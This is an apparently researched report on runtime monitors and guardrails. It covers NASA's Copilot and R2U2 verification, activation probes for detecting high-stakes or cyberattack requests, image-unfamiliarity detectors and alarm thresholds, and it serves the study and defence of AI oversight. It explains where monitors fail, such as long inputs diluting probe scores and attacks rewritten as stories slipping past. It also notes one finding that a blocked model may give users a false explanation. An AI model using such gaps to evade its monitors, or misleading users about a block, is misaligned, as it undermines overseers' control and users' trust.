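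### Layered guardrails and swappable parts

Developers of language-model products usually call their monitors guardrails, particularly when the monitor can also block or change something. Several research groups and companies have published designs for combining them. Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, propose a reference architecture from CSIRO's Data61 unit, based on a review of 32 studies. It has four components:

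- the external environment, which includes users, tools, knowledge bases and other agents
- the agent, which gathers context, plans, carries out the steps and keeps a memory
- the guardrails, which check prompts, intermediate results and final results, as well as items such as plans, memory and tool use
- a recording system called AgentOps, which logs what the agent and guardrails did, together with the model version and the time.

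The architecture also lists possible responses for each place a guardrail can be put. For example, a guardrail on a final result can filter or modify the text, while one on a tool can block the call, retry it or ask a person. The name comes from a common picture in risk management, in which each slice of cheese has holes but a stack covers most of them.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues claim that developers can move individual layers to other agents with minimal adjustments. Their example is a content-moderation guardrail that works in both a customer-service chatbot and a social media platform. The code may well run in both, but the two services receive different shares of harmful messages, so the guardrail's threshold may need changing. Operational validation of the architecture is outside the study's scope.

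In 2026, developers using NeMo Guardrails, an open-source framework from NVIDIA, can plug in their own model client or replace the entire framework that calls the models, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.22.0. LangChain, a library that NeMo Guardrails used to install automatically, is now optional. Most configurations from the previous version still work, but some need rewriting, so even an upgrade of NeMo Guardrails can break the interface.

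The framework also includes a fake model, which lets developers test whether an alarm triggers the right response without paying for a real model. This doesn't show how often the guardrail detects harm in real replies. In version 0.21.0, NVIDIA added a function that checks a message without generating a full reply, and an optional engine that runs several checks in parallel, so the delay is closer to that of the slowest check than to the sum of them all. If the engine doesn't support a configuration, the framework falls back to the older engine, so a team could lose the speed gain by adding a check.

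Neither Shamsujjoha and colleagues nor NVIDIA's release notes report how much engineering time swappable parts save, or whether error rates stay the same after a swap. *Persona Guardrail* does report that a separate serving design cut the delay of each call by about 30% compared with its earlier general-purpose design. Evidence from live use is scarce for monitoring in general. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluate monitoring in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from outside the academic literature and from vendors' own claims. The case for modular guardrails therefore rests mainly on general software experience, where replaceable parts are easier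 to maintain.

### When every part meets its contract

The main objection to modular designs is that they can hide interactions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the Orchideas Framework* makes the general point that an agent system's behaviour emerges from interactions that no single component's specification can fully predict. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* that an agent's success and safety depend on how the model and scaffold work together.

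Suppose a bank's assistant has a privacy filter and a payment monitor. The filter removes all names from the text before passing it on. The monitor's contract assumes that the text contains the payee's name and guarantees an alarm if that name is not on an approved list. If the developers place the filter before the monitor, the monitor never receives a name, so it never raises an alarm. Both components still meet their contracts, because the monitor's guarantee applies only to text that contains the payee's name.

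Compositional assurance builds a safety argument for a system from the contracts of its parts. Engineers must check that each component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. In the bank's case, they could find the conflict by comparing the two documents before running any code.

Bensalem and colleagues apply this method to a care robot that a language model directs. The user layer guarantees that the robot's plan contains only authorised destinations and follows the rules. The operational layer assumes this and guarantees that the robot acts only under conditions for which it has approval, so it removes a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer assumes those conditions and guarantees that the robot avoids collisions and limits its force. If the three guarantees hold with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all of them hold is at least

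p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

If each of the three layers works with probability 0.99, the system works with probability at least 0.97, even if the failures are not independent. The system fails 3% of the time in the worst case, when the layers' failures never coincide, and 1% of the time when they always coincide.

In the Swiss cheese picture, several layers look for the same harm and any one of them can catch it, so the calculation is different. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful cases would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same cases. Correlated errors are therefore dangerous when layers back each other up, whereas they only make the bound for the robot's three layers too pessimistic. Correlation is likely when several layers use the same language model, and Bensalem and colleagues note that even different models share much of their training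 data.

Bensalem and colleagues give only illustrative probabilities and acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for estimating the real ones for language-model agents, because each step depends on the previous ones. Their bound also covers only safety, so a robot that refused every task could satisfy it.

Engineers can compare only the assumptions that someone has written down. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) suggests that a hard block may lead a model tuned for helpfulness to give the user a false explanation. A contract that covers only the blocked action would not reveal this. Even if the components' contracts are compatible, the team still has to test the assembled product, including the messages users see after a monitor intervenes.

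## Rebuilding research monitor code for flight

A contract specifies what a monitor should do, but engineers still need code that does it on flight hardware, and research code is rarely ready for that. Two groups working with NASA have described how they prepared their code for flight. The Copilot team rewrote most of its framework and later built a tool to prove that the generated C code matches the specification. The developers of R2U2, the engine NASA chose for the Lunar Gateway, kept their engine and tested it much more thoroughly. Both tools check written rules, so neither is a learned monitor.

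### Copilot as a research project

In September 2008 NASA contracted the software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace to study avionics monitoring. *Copilot 3* (Perez, Dedden and Goodloe, 2020) reports that the researchers first surveyed existing tools. Most did not suit avionics, could not meet its strict timing limits, or required extensive changes to the monitored code, so the researchers wrote their own tool, Copilot. Its monitors had to leave the aircraft's functions and timing unchanged, avoid triggering recertification, and fit within the spare size, weight and power. Copilot therefore samples variables in the flight software at intervals, and its monitors run in constant time and memory.

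Goodloe and colleagues describe the early years as an academic project. A "small army" of interns sketched ideas, built prototypes, wrote papers and started again. After years of student additions, the code was, in the team's words, "a bit of a mess".

Flight engineers complained that Copilot could read only single variables. Flight software in C usually groups related values in a struct (such as the coordinates of a GPS position) or an array (such as the voltages of ten battery cells). To monitor a position, someone had to write extra C code that unpacked the struct and passed each value to Copilot separately. The engineers found this too clumsy, so the researchers wrote a lot of custom code for each monitor, even though Copilot was meant to generate such code.

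### The rewrite

Copilot generated its C code with third-party software that could not handle structs or arrays. The team wrote a new code generator, which required rewriting most of the framework. The team also removed unused features that students had added, dead or badly written code, and poorly maintained open-source packages.

When the team removed packages, it lost the useful ability to call theorem provers to check whether a specification had the properties its writer wanted. This feature depended on several packages that nobody supported any more, and the team lacked the resources to maintain them. By 2024, Goodloe and colleagues again listed theorem proving among Copilot's features.

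*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the new generator with a thermostat. The C program stores the last five temperatures in an array, initially all 19.5 °C. At each step it computes their average, turns the heating on if the average is below 18 °C or off if it is above 21 °C, and replaces the oldest value with the newest. After a reading of 38.2 °C, the average is 23.2 °C, so the program turns the heating off. If the next reading is 5.9 °C, the average falls to 20.5 °C and the program sends no command. Because the array has a fixed length, engineers know before the flight how much memory it needs.

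The generated code also copies all its inputs at the start of each step. Without the copies, the flight computer could interrupt the monitor halfway through a check and update a variable. The monitor would then use an old value and a new one for the same quantity. A test on recorded data might never reveal this fault, because nothing updates the variables while the monitor runs.

### Class C monitors from a Class D generator

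NASA sorts its software into six classes, from A for human-rated space systems to F for general-purpose computing and business software. The software's class and safety-critical status determine its minimum requirements. These classes are separate from civil aviation's assurance levels, which also start at A.

NASA's Class C includes mission support software and aeronautic vehicles, while Class D covers basic science, engineering design and research software. The drone monitors for unsafe mode changes and loss of separation were critical flight software, so they had to meet Class C criteria. Copilot could stay in Class D because it runs only on a developer's computer and NASA allows software subsystems within one project to belong to different classes.

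Under this arrangement, the team does not have to meet Class C requirements for the whole framework, but a fault in the generator could put the same error into every monitor it produces. The safety argument for a Class C monitor therefore needs evidence about the generated C code as well as evidence that the team develops Copilot carefully.

### Process and random testing

The team adopted NASA's software engineering requirements, which meant writing a software plan, a coding standard, requirements and a design description. Developers must now trace every code change to a recorded issue and a milestone. Before merging a bug fix, they supply a script that reproduces the bug and shows that the new code removes it. The process is designed so that the team can check part of its compliance automatically. Outside contributors follow the same process and sign a licence agreement.

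Copilot can run a specification directly in an interpreter on a developer's machine, or its generator can turn the specification into C. QuickCheck, a random testing tool, produces large numbers of specifications, and the tests compare the interpreter's output with the C program's. If the outputs differ, at least one is wrong. The tests run before any code enters the main version.

Random tests take little effort and cover cases that nobody would think to write. But Scott and colleagues doubt that such tests would have found some of the memory errors that a proof later revealed, a few of which had gone unnoticed for years.

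### Proving that the C code matches the specification

Proving the generator correct for every possible specification is one way to rule out generator errors, but such projects have usually taken several people several years. The Copilot team had less money and time, so it built CopilotVerifier, which proves each generated monitor correct separately. The work took just under a year and relied heavily on existing tools. Engineers have to run the verifier again whenever a specification changes, but each run needs little human input.

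The proof has four steps:

1. The verifier translates the specification into logical formulas.
2. It compiles the C code with Clang, a widely used compiler, and simulates the result with symbols in place of actual numbers. This produces a second set of formulas.
3. It checks that the specification and the C program start with the same stored values.
4. It assumes that the stored values match at some arbitrary step, advances both by one step, and checks that they still match and that both raise the same alarms with the same data.

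The proof uses mathematical induction. If the two match at the start, and a match at any step guarantees a match at the next, they match forever. An automatic solver does the checks. The thermostat needs five for the starting values and 44 for the step. Of the 44, ten compare stored temperatures, 30 check that the program never reads or writes outside its array, and four check the heating commands.

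The verifier found several errors in Copilot while the team was developing it, including unsafe memory access and invalid C code. One error was in the function that returns the sign of a number. The specification gave 0 for the sign of zero, but the C code gave 1. A monitor that used this function to tell whether a drone was climbing would have treated level flight as a climb. The team corrected all the reported errors.

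Scott and colleagues also tried the verifier on a published algorithm for keeping a drone well clear of other aircraft. The monitor raises an alarm when another aircraft is too close, or soon will be, both horizontally and vertically. The solver proved the one substantial goal in less than a second.

### What the proof leaves unproved

The proof shows that two descriptions of a monitor specify the same behaviour. A safety official also needs to know whether that behaviour is right and whether the rest of the system uses the monitor correctly.

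| What the proof takes for granted | What could still go wrong | How a team can check |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | It describes the wrong hazard or uses an unsuitable threshold | Run it in the interpreter and with a simulation of the vehicle |
| The compiler | The flight build uses another compiler or other settings, which change the program's behaviour | Test the flight build, or use a formally verified compiler |
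| The functions that respond to alarms | One overwrites the monitor's memory or fails to make the vehicle safe | Review and test these functions separately |
| The inputs and the timing of steps | The monitor receives the wrong signal or runs at the wrong rate | Test the complete application on the target hardware |
| Limits that the engineer declares for the inputs | A real value exceeds them | Check the inputs before the monitor uses them |
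| The verifier's own model of C and Copilot | An error in the model hides an error in the monitor | Compare the results with the interpreter |

The well-clear monitor receives its distance and time thresholds from the surrounding application, and the verifier treats them as unknown numbers. The proof therefore holds for all threshold values, including values that would trigger the alarm too late to avoid a collision.

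Timing creates a similar gap because the specification defines the average in steps, not seconds. If the flight software calls the thermostat once a second, its five-step average covers five seconds. At ten calls a second, the average covers half a second and smooths out much less noise. The code would match its specification in both cases.

Rounding error in decimal calculations also needs separate attention, because by default the verifier checks only that the specification and the C program apply the same operations in the same order. A rounding error that puts an aircraft on the wrong side of a threshold could therefore pass. An optional mode handles basic arithmetic more precisely, but it stops when a monitor uses functions such as sine or cosine.

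An equivalence proof would establish even less for a learned monitor. Engineers could in principle prove that an activation probe's deployed code computes the same score as the research code. That would catch programming mistakes made during the rewrite, but it would not show that a high score means danger, because there is no specification of what the weights should detect.

### Ogma and the drone flights

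A verified monitor still needs data from the vehicle. According to Perez and colleagues, in 2020 engineers connected each monitor to the core Flight System by hand. They wrote an application that subscribed to the right messages, copied the data into the variables that Copilot reads, called the monitor at each step and provided functions to report violations.

The compiler catches some mistakes in this code, such as a missing variable or one of the wrong type. It won't detect that an engineer has copied a motor temperature into the variable for the battery temperature if both have the same type. The monitor would run normally but check the motor instead of the battery. Goodloe and colleagues warn that errors in connecting monitors can cause a whole mission to fail.

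Ogma generates the complete application around a monitor. An engineer supplies the properties on the command line, in a file or through a system-design tool. Ogma produces the connecting code and uses Copilot for the monitor itself. It supports the core Flight System, the Robot Operating System and F Prime, the framework used on the Ingenuity Mars helicopter. This reduces copying mistakes and forgotten steps, but Ogma can't correct a property that names the wrong signal, and the proof doesn't cover the connecting code. Scott and colleagues plan to extend Ogma to produce assurance evidence for the whole application.

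At NASA's Langley Research Center, the Copilot team and local engineers built a core Flight System application that warned of dangerous mode changes before they happened, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying it on a drone, they supplied a proof that the C code matched the specification. They also supplied weaker evidence, from random tests and memory measurements, that the monitors would not crash and would use bounded time and memory.

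The monitors reached service at the intended level. Perez, Goodloe and Dedden report in *Runtime Verification of Hard Realtime Systems with Copilot* that NASA has flown monitors classified as mission support software, which belongs to Class C. Scott and colleagues also report that Copilot's code was used on Class C missions. Neither account gives the number of flights or how many alarms were correct, so the flights are much better evidence for the code than for the monitors' usefulness.

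Copilot's home page dates version 4.2 to January 2025. *copilot-language* (Dedden, Pike and colleagues, 2026) lists nine further releases up to version 4.8 in July 2026, which matches the team's promise of a release every two months. In a 2025 message to Haskell programmers, Perez wrote that Ogma's developers were also working on a graphical interface that would let users refine requirements, generate monitors and follow live missions.

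### R2U2 and the Lunar Gateway

After surveying the available verification tools, NASA chose R2U2 for the Gateway, starting with the Vehicle System Manager. It chose R2U2 mainly for its unobtrusive design, its record of monitoring safety-critical systems in real time, and its open-source C code, which worked with the core Flight System. Engineers had already fitted a hardware version into the spare space on a chip that controlled the knee of NASA's Robonaut2 robot.

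Copilot generates a new C program for each specification, while R2U2 is a general engine that evaluates the formulas engineers give it. A team can therefore test the R2U2 engine once and use it for many monitors, although an error in the engine could affect all of them.

Kempa and colleagues call academic research software "gradware". Its developers work for publication, so they often neglect documentation and tests beyond what reviewers of a paper expect. In June 2022 they described how they were bringing R2U2 up to flight standard. NASA's rules for the Vehicle System Manager required unit tests, which check individual functions, to exercise every line and every branch. R2U2 then had 66 unit tests:

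| | Total | Share covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable lines | 577 | 98.1% | about 11 |
| Branches | 2,276 | 52.3% | about 1,086 |

Kempa and colleagues attribute the low branch coverage to statements that print debugging messages. These statements use a common C idiom, a loop that always stops after one pass. The compiler still creates a jump back to the start of the loop, which the coverage tool counts as a branch even though no test can make the program take it. The jumps do not appear in the version for deployment.

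The explanation is plausible, since such statements can occur throughout a program. But Kempa and colleagues give no branch coverage figure for the deployment version, so a reviewer cannot tell whether some of the 1,086 were real branches that nobody had tested. Measuring coverage without the debugging statements would show whether any were.

The developers also compared R2U2's output with the output of a slower, simpler Python program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs. A core set of 50 tests ran in under a minute, so programmers could run it after every small change. Randomly generated formulas and inputs tested cases outside the fixed set. The method resembles Copilot's comparison between interpreter and C code and has the same weakness. If both programs implement the same wrong meaning of a formula, their outputs will match and the comparison will miss the error.

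Every change also triggered several code analysis tools and checks for memory errors. These automatic runs did not measure speed, because small differences between test computers can distort the results. The developers tuned performance on the target hardware instead.

At the time of the 2022 account, R2U2 was still being readied for flight. The Gateway engineers were writing specifications with it, and its developers were preparing a user's guide, a developer's guide and a description of its programming interface.

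### What the teams had to pay for

Copilot's open-source release took almost 18 months to pass through NASA's process. Security reviewers checked that it exposed no sensitive information, lawyers reviewed the licence of every library, and everyone who had worked on the project had to sign a release, which meant finding many former interns. Goodloe and colleagues still value the result because it brought in hobbyists as well as users and contributors from industry and universities. They say that having users helps a project mature and get funding.

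The team said it could not have succeeded without a full-time employee to lead development and a contractor to work on documentation. Students continued to explore new ideas but no longer did the main work. The verifier was also hard to staff because it uses advanced features of the programming language Haskell that few developers know, and training them takes time.

The team also has to explain its evidence to the people who approve the software. The solver's formulas are hard to read, so the verifier can print a plain description of what each one establishes. In 2026, three years after first publishing the verifier, Scott and colleagues were still working to make this evidence acceptable to auditors. A laboratory that plans a similar transfer should involve its reviewers before it chooses a proof method, or they may not know how to assess the finished proof.

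## How learned monitors fail when research data give way to live traffic

Developers of a learned monitor have no specification to check it against, as the Copilot team had for its C code, so they judge it by its scores on test cases. Those scores may be a poor guide to its performance on live traffic that looks different. Researchers have measured this gap for activation probes on language models and for detectors of unfamiliar images in vehicles and aircraft.

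### How an activation probe works

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. These depend on the surrounding text as well as the token, so "shot" has different activations in a conversation about photography than in one about a gun.

A probe reads these lists, often at a single layer near the middle of the model. In a linear probe, the weighted sum of a token's activations is that token's score. The simplest version then averages the scores over the whole text:

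f(S) = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here S is the text, n is the number of tokens, x₁ to xₙ are the tokens' activations, and w is the list of weights. The program adds a learned constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if that number is above the threshold. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the host model, which stays unchanged, and adjust the weights and the constant until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

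Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations that the host model computes anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their main probe needs about a millionth as much computation as a separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters.

### A probe trained on synthetic conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect high-stakes interactions, conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical treatment or investments. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about 8,000 short training examples in four languages. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and tested them on six datasets from other sources, including clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, texts about mental health, and requests that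 involved tools.

The main probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916, similar to medium-sized language models doing the same job. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The result is good evidence that a probe can work on data unlike its training set.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms directly affect users.

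The test was also easier than live use because the researchers discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which a deployed monitor would still have to judge. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human checks mostly agreed with the labels. On the mental health texts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers don't know why. Single words could also mislead the main probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

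Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes, and with more examples they did better than the best prompted language model. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so a set of 32 needs sixteen of them. If one live conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, someone would have to read about 16,000 to find that many.

None of the texts in this study was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts about a million.

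### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked only what users sent to it. The task is difficult because harmful requests can closely resemble those of security engineers defending a system.

The researchers left some kinds of data out of training, partly because training on long inputs takes a lot of compute. They used the validation data to choose thresholds and pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design.

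| Kind of data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes, none about coding | Yes, all about coding |
| Short harmless questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations of several turns, harmful and harmless | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long inputs, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten to avoid detection | No | No | Yes |

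No prompt appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The paper breaks down 3,175 training examples into 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary requests and only 41 attacks spread over several turns.

The researchers made the harmless long inputs, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by adding large amounts of related program code to ordinary requests. They made the long attacks in a similar way, so a long attack contained the same kind of harmful request as a short one, surrounded by far more harmless text.

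### How a long input hides a harmful passage

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
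| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 27.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The averaged linear probe caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. A small calculation with invented scores shows why. Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens that each score +4, every other token scores −1, and the alarm sounds when the average is above 0. In a message of 40 tokens, the average is

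(20 × 4 − 20 × 1) / 40 = 1.5

and the alarm sounds. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the same passage gives

(20 × 4 − 899,980 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1

and the alarm stays silent.

An attention probe uses a second set of learned weights to make some tokens count more than others in the average, but harmless tokens can still outweigh a harmful passage in a long message. If each harmful token counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, the passage carries 99% of the total weight in the short message but only 0.3% in the long one, so the long message's average is again close to −1.

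In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs but missed nearly nine out of ten attacks. This contradicts their claim at one point in the text that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs.

### Taking the highest-scoring window

As a remedy, Kramár and colleagues chose a rolling-window probe for further experiments. It computes a weighted average within every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest result as its score. In the example, at least one window lies entirely inside the harmful passage, so the score is 4 however long the input is. The probe missed only 3.03% of long attacks, although the researchers had trained it without long inputs.

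Taking a maximum risks false alarms because a single misleading window is enough to trigger one. Suppose each harmless window has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. A message of 1,000 tokens would then raise a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. The real figures would differ because neighbouring windows overlap. In practice, one design that used the highest-scoring single tokens raised alarms on 82% of the long harmless inputs, compared with 1.23% for the rolling-window probe.

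McKenzie and colleagues tried a simpler rolling-window probe on their short conversations, and it did worse than probes that averaged over the whole text. They think high stakes often depend on the entire conversation, whereas a request for help with an attack may occupy one sentence. A team that moves a probe to another product therefore needs to know how long that product's inputs are and whether the signs of harm are concentrated in one place or spread through the text.

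The attention probe also learned to handle long inputs when the researchers trained it on them, and it then missed 1.34% of long attacks. This training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit into the processors' memory. A company that trains one probe might accept that cost, but it would have been harder to accept in the researchers' automated search, which generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs.

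The miss rates of 3.03% and 1.34% may not be directly comparable. The other miss rates for long attacks all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 231, so 3.03% means seven missed attacks. The 1.34% rate doesn't fit that total, which suggests that the researchers tested the probe trained on long inputs on a different set. The paper's appendices don't resolve this, because they list 1,718 long attacks in the test set but only 436 in total after the researchers removed overlaps with the training data. The original attention probe missed 203 of 231 long attacks, a failure too large for this uncertainty to matter.

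### Which classifier did best?

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of the rolling-window probe has a test error of 2.50%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2.21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 2.04%, the lowest of any classifier. Yet their text says the variant "outperforms all LLMs", when it beats only Flash Lite. Two other rolling-window probes did beat all three Gemini models under an earlier weighting that gave missed attacks less importance, so the claim may be left over from an older draft. Elsewhere the researchers call the probes' performance "comparable" to that of Flash and Pro, which fits the wide error bars better.

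The test error also hides the worst failure, because it is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The attention probe therefore scores slightly better than Flash Lite even though it missed 88% of long attacks. A team that wants to adopt a published monitor should ask for its error rates on each kind of input, because an average may hide a high error rate on a kind that is common in its own product.

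The rolling-window design solved the problem of length but not the other shifts. It missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, and it missed 42.46% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large model that read the text itself, still missed 20.65% of the rewritten attacks. Kramár and colleagues say the findings informed Google's use of probes in the public version of Gemini, but the error rates they publish all come from offline tests.

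### When a probe learns the wrong feature

A probe can fail even if the length and format of its inputs stay the same. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes meant to recognise true statements failed on simple negations. Such a probe may have learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data. Similarly, if most harmful training requests are blunt and most harmless ones are polite, a probe can separate them by tone. It will then do well on test data from the same source but miss a polite harmful request.

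Even a modest change of subject can weaken a learned monitor. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another, with the same host model. A probe that compared activations with a set of reference examples reached 0.75, which still leaves many errors.

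Some probes keep working when their inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which obligation belongs to which party. It varied the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of competing information, one at a time and without retraining the probes. In all six host models, the probe still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. But live traffic may change in several of these ways at once, and good results on each change alone don't guarantee a good result on the combination.

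### Unfamiliar images in cars and aircraft

Engineers who work with cameras often use a different kind of learned monitor, an out-of-distribution detector, to identify unfamiliar inputs. It measures how far a new image, or the network's response to it, departs from the training data, so it needs no examples of dangerous situations. The taxiing system from Collins Aerospace included such a monitor.

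An unfamiliar image isn't always one that the network gets wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make this point for networks that find the runway during landing. They distinguish monitors by what each one checks:

- whether the aircraft is within its approved operating conditions, such as position and weather
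- whether the image resembles the training data
- whether this particular network is likely to make a mistake on it.

Dario and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as only a rough proxy for error, because a network might find a snow-covered runway it has never seen before yet miss an ordinary one in clear weather. Testing only whether a detector recognises unfamiliar images therefore doesn't show that it prevents mistakes.

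Most benchmarks for out-of-distribution detectors mix images of familiar things with images of new ones and measure how well the detector separates them, usually by AUROC. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports separate averages for new images that are close to the training data and those that are far from it. Bad weather poses another problem because it makes familiar things, such as cars and pedestrians, look different. The same paper claims to offer the first comprehensive benchmark of standard detectors on such changes in appearance, so developers of earlier detectors had little evidence of how those detectors would perform in fog or snow.

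Detectors of unfamiliar objects have done poorly in recent tests that change how objects look. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) applied the same change in appearance to familiar and unfamiliar objects, as a change in the weather would. Detectors that relied on information about the training data fell to an AUROC of around 0.5, no better than chance. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), most existing detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.69 when familiar objects looked different, while the paper's own method reached 0.80. Both papers propose new detectors, which creates an incentive to choose tests on which existing ones do badly. Still, both report that a detector can confuse a familiar object in unusual conditions with a new object.

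Recognising the change in conditions may be easier. A method in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) separated normal driving images from images of adverse conditions with an AUROC of 0.83. Such a method could help decide when a car should slow down, but it doesn't show whether the car's network still recognises pedestrians.

Researchers disagree about whether bad weather should raise an alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many users would prefer a network that keeps working through mild changes, and that training it to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs can make it worse at this. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some changes remove the information the network needs. An alarm is then appropriate even if the network happens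 to guess correctly. Both can be right about different images. An alarm would cause a needless stop in light mist that the network handles well, but could prevent a collision in dense fog. Engineers can set the boundary only by testing the host network in both conditions.

Published rankings are a poor guide to which detector to use. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared five detectors and found that the best one changed in seven of 13 deployment settings. It also found that a benchmark image labeled as unfamiliar was a duplicate of one in the familiar set. A team would do better to compare detectors on images from its own cameras than to choose the one that ranked first on a benchmark.

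### What no offline test set can settle

An offline test can measure how often a monitor misses each kind of case in the test set, but not how common each kind will be in service. If 5% of attacks on Gemini were long and the rest short, the attention probe would miss about 14% of all attacks. If half were long, it would miss 49%. The proportion may also change after release, because people trying to get past a monitor will look for inputs it handles badly.

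Statistical guarantees have the same limit. Bensalem, who also worked on the contracts for the care robot, took up such guarantees in an earlier paper with other colleagues. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose running a neural network alongside a monitor and guaranteeing that

P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

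The guarantee is that, with confidence greater than 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε on inputs drawn from the distribution the system receives in operation. If engineers estimate the error rate from data with a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how weather weakens a related guarantee for object detection. Engineers use calibration data to choose a threshold that keeps the average loss, such as the share of objects missed, below a limit. This method assumes that live images follow the same distribution as the calibration data. Weather breaks that assumption because a car that enters fog may record minutes of foggy images, which may be rare in the calibration data. The limit then rises by the largest possible loss multiplied by a measure of the distance between the calibration and live distributions. If the largest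 loss is 1 and the distance is 0.3, a limit of 10% rises to 40%. Engineers can't calculate the distance for weather they have never recorded.

Other changes happen too slowly for any single input to look unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a new road layout and recommends looking for shifts across many inputs as well as for individual unusual inputs. A test set collected before the road changed can't contain the new layout.

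Misses in live traffic also take a lot of work to count. In the earlier invented example with 100,000 live cases, the ten that the monitor missed were among almost 99,000 that raised no alarm. A reviewer who read unflagged cases at random would have to read nearly 10,000, on average, to find one miss.

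## Setting alarm thresholds and cutting the cost of monitoring

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, each consisting of a user's message and the model's reply. Suppose also that 100 of them are harmful and that a monitor catches 90 of those. Whether anyone can use the monitor's alarms then depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
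|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 90 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 90 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | about 90 | 90 | 50% |

If the product blocks every flagged exchange, a person who sends 20 harmless messages a day will have one blocked about every five days at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about every 100 days at 0.05%. Some people will be blocked much more often than this average. A chemistry teacher, for example, will trigger a chemical-weapons monitor more often than someone who asks for recipes.

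### Why balanced test data say little about this

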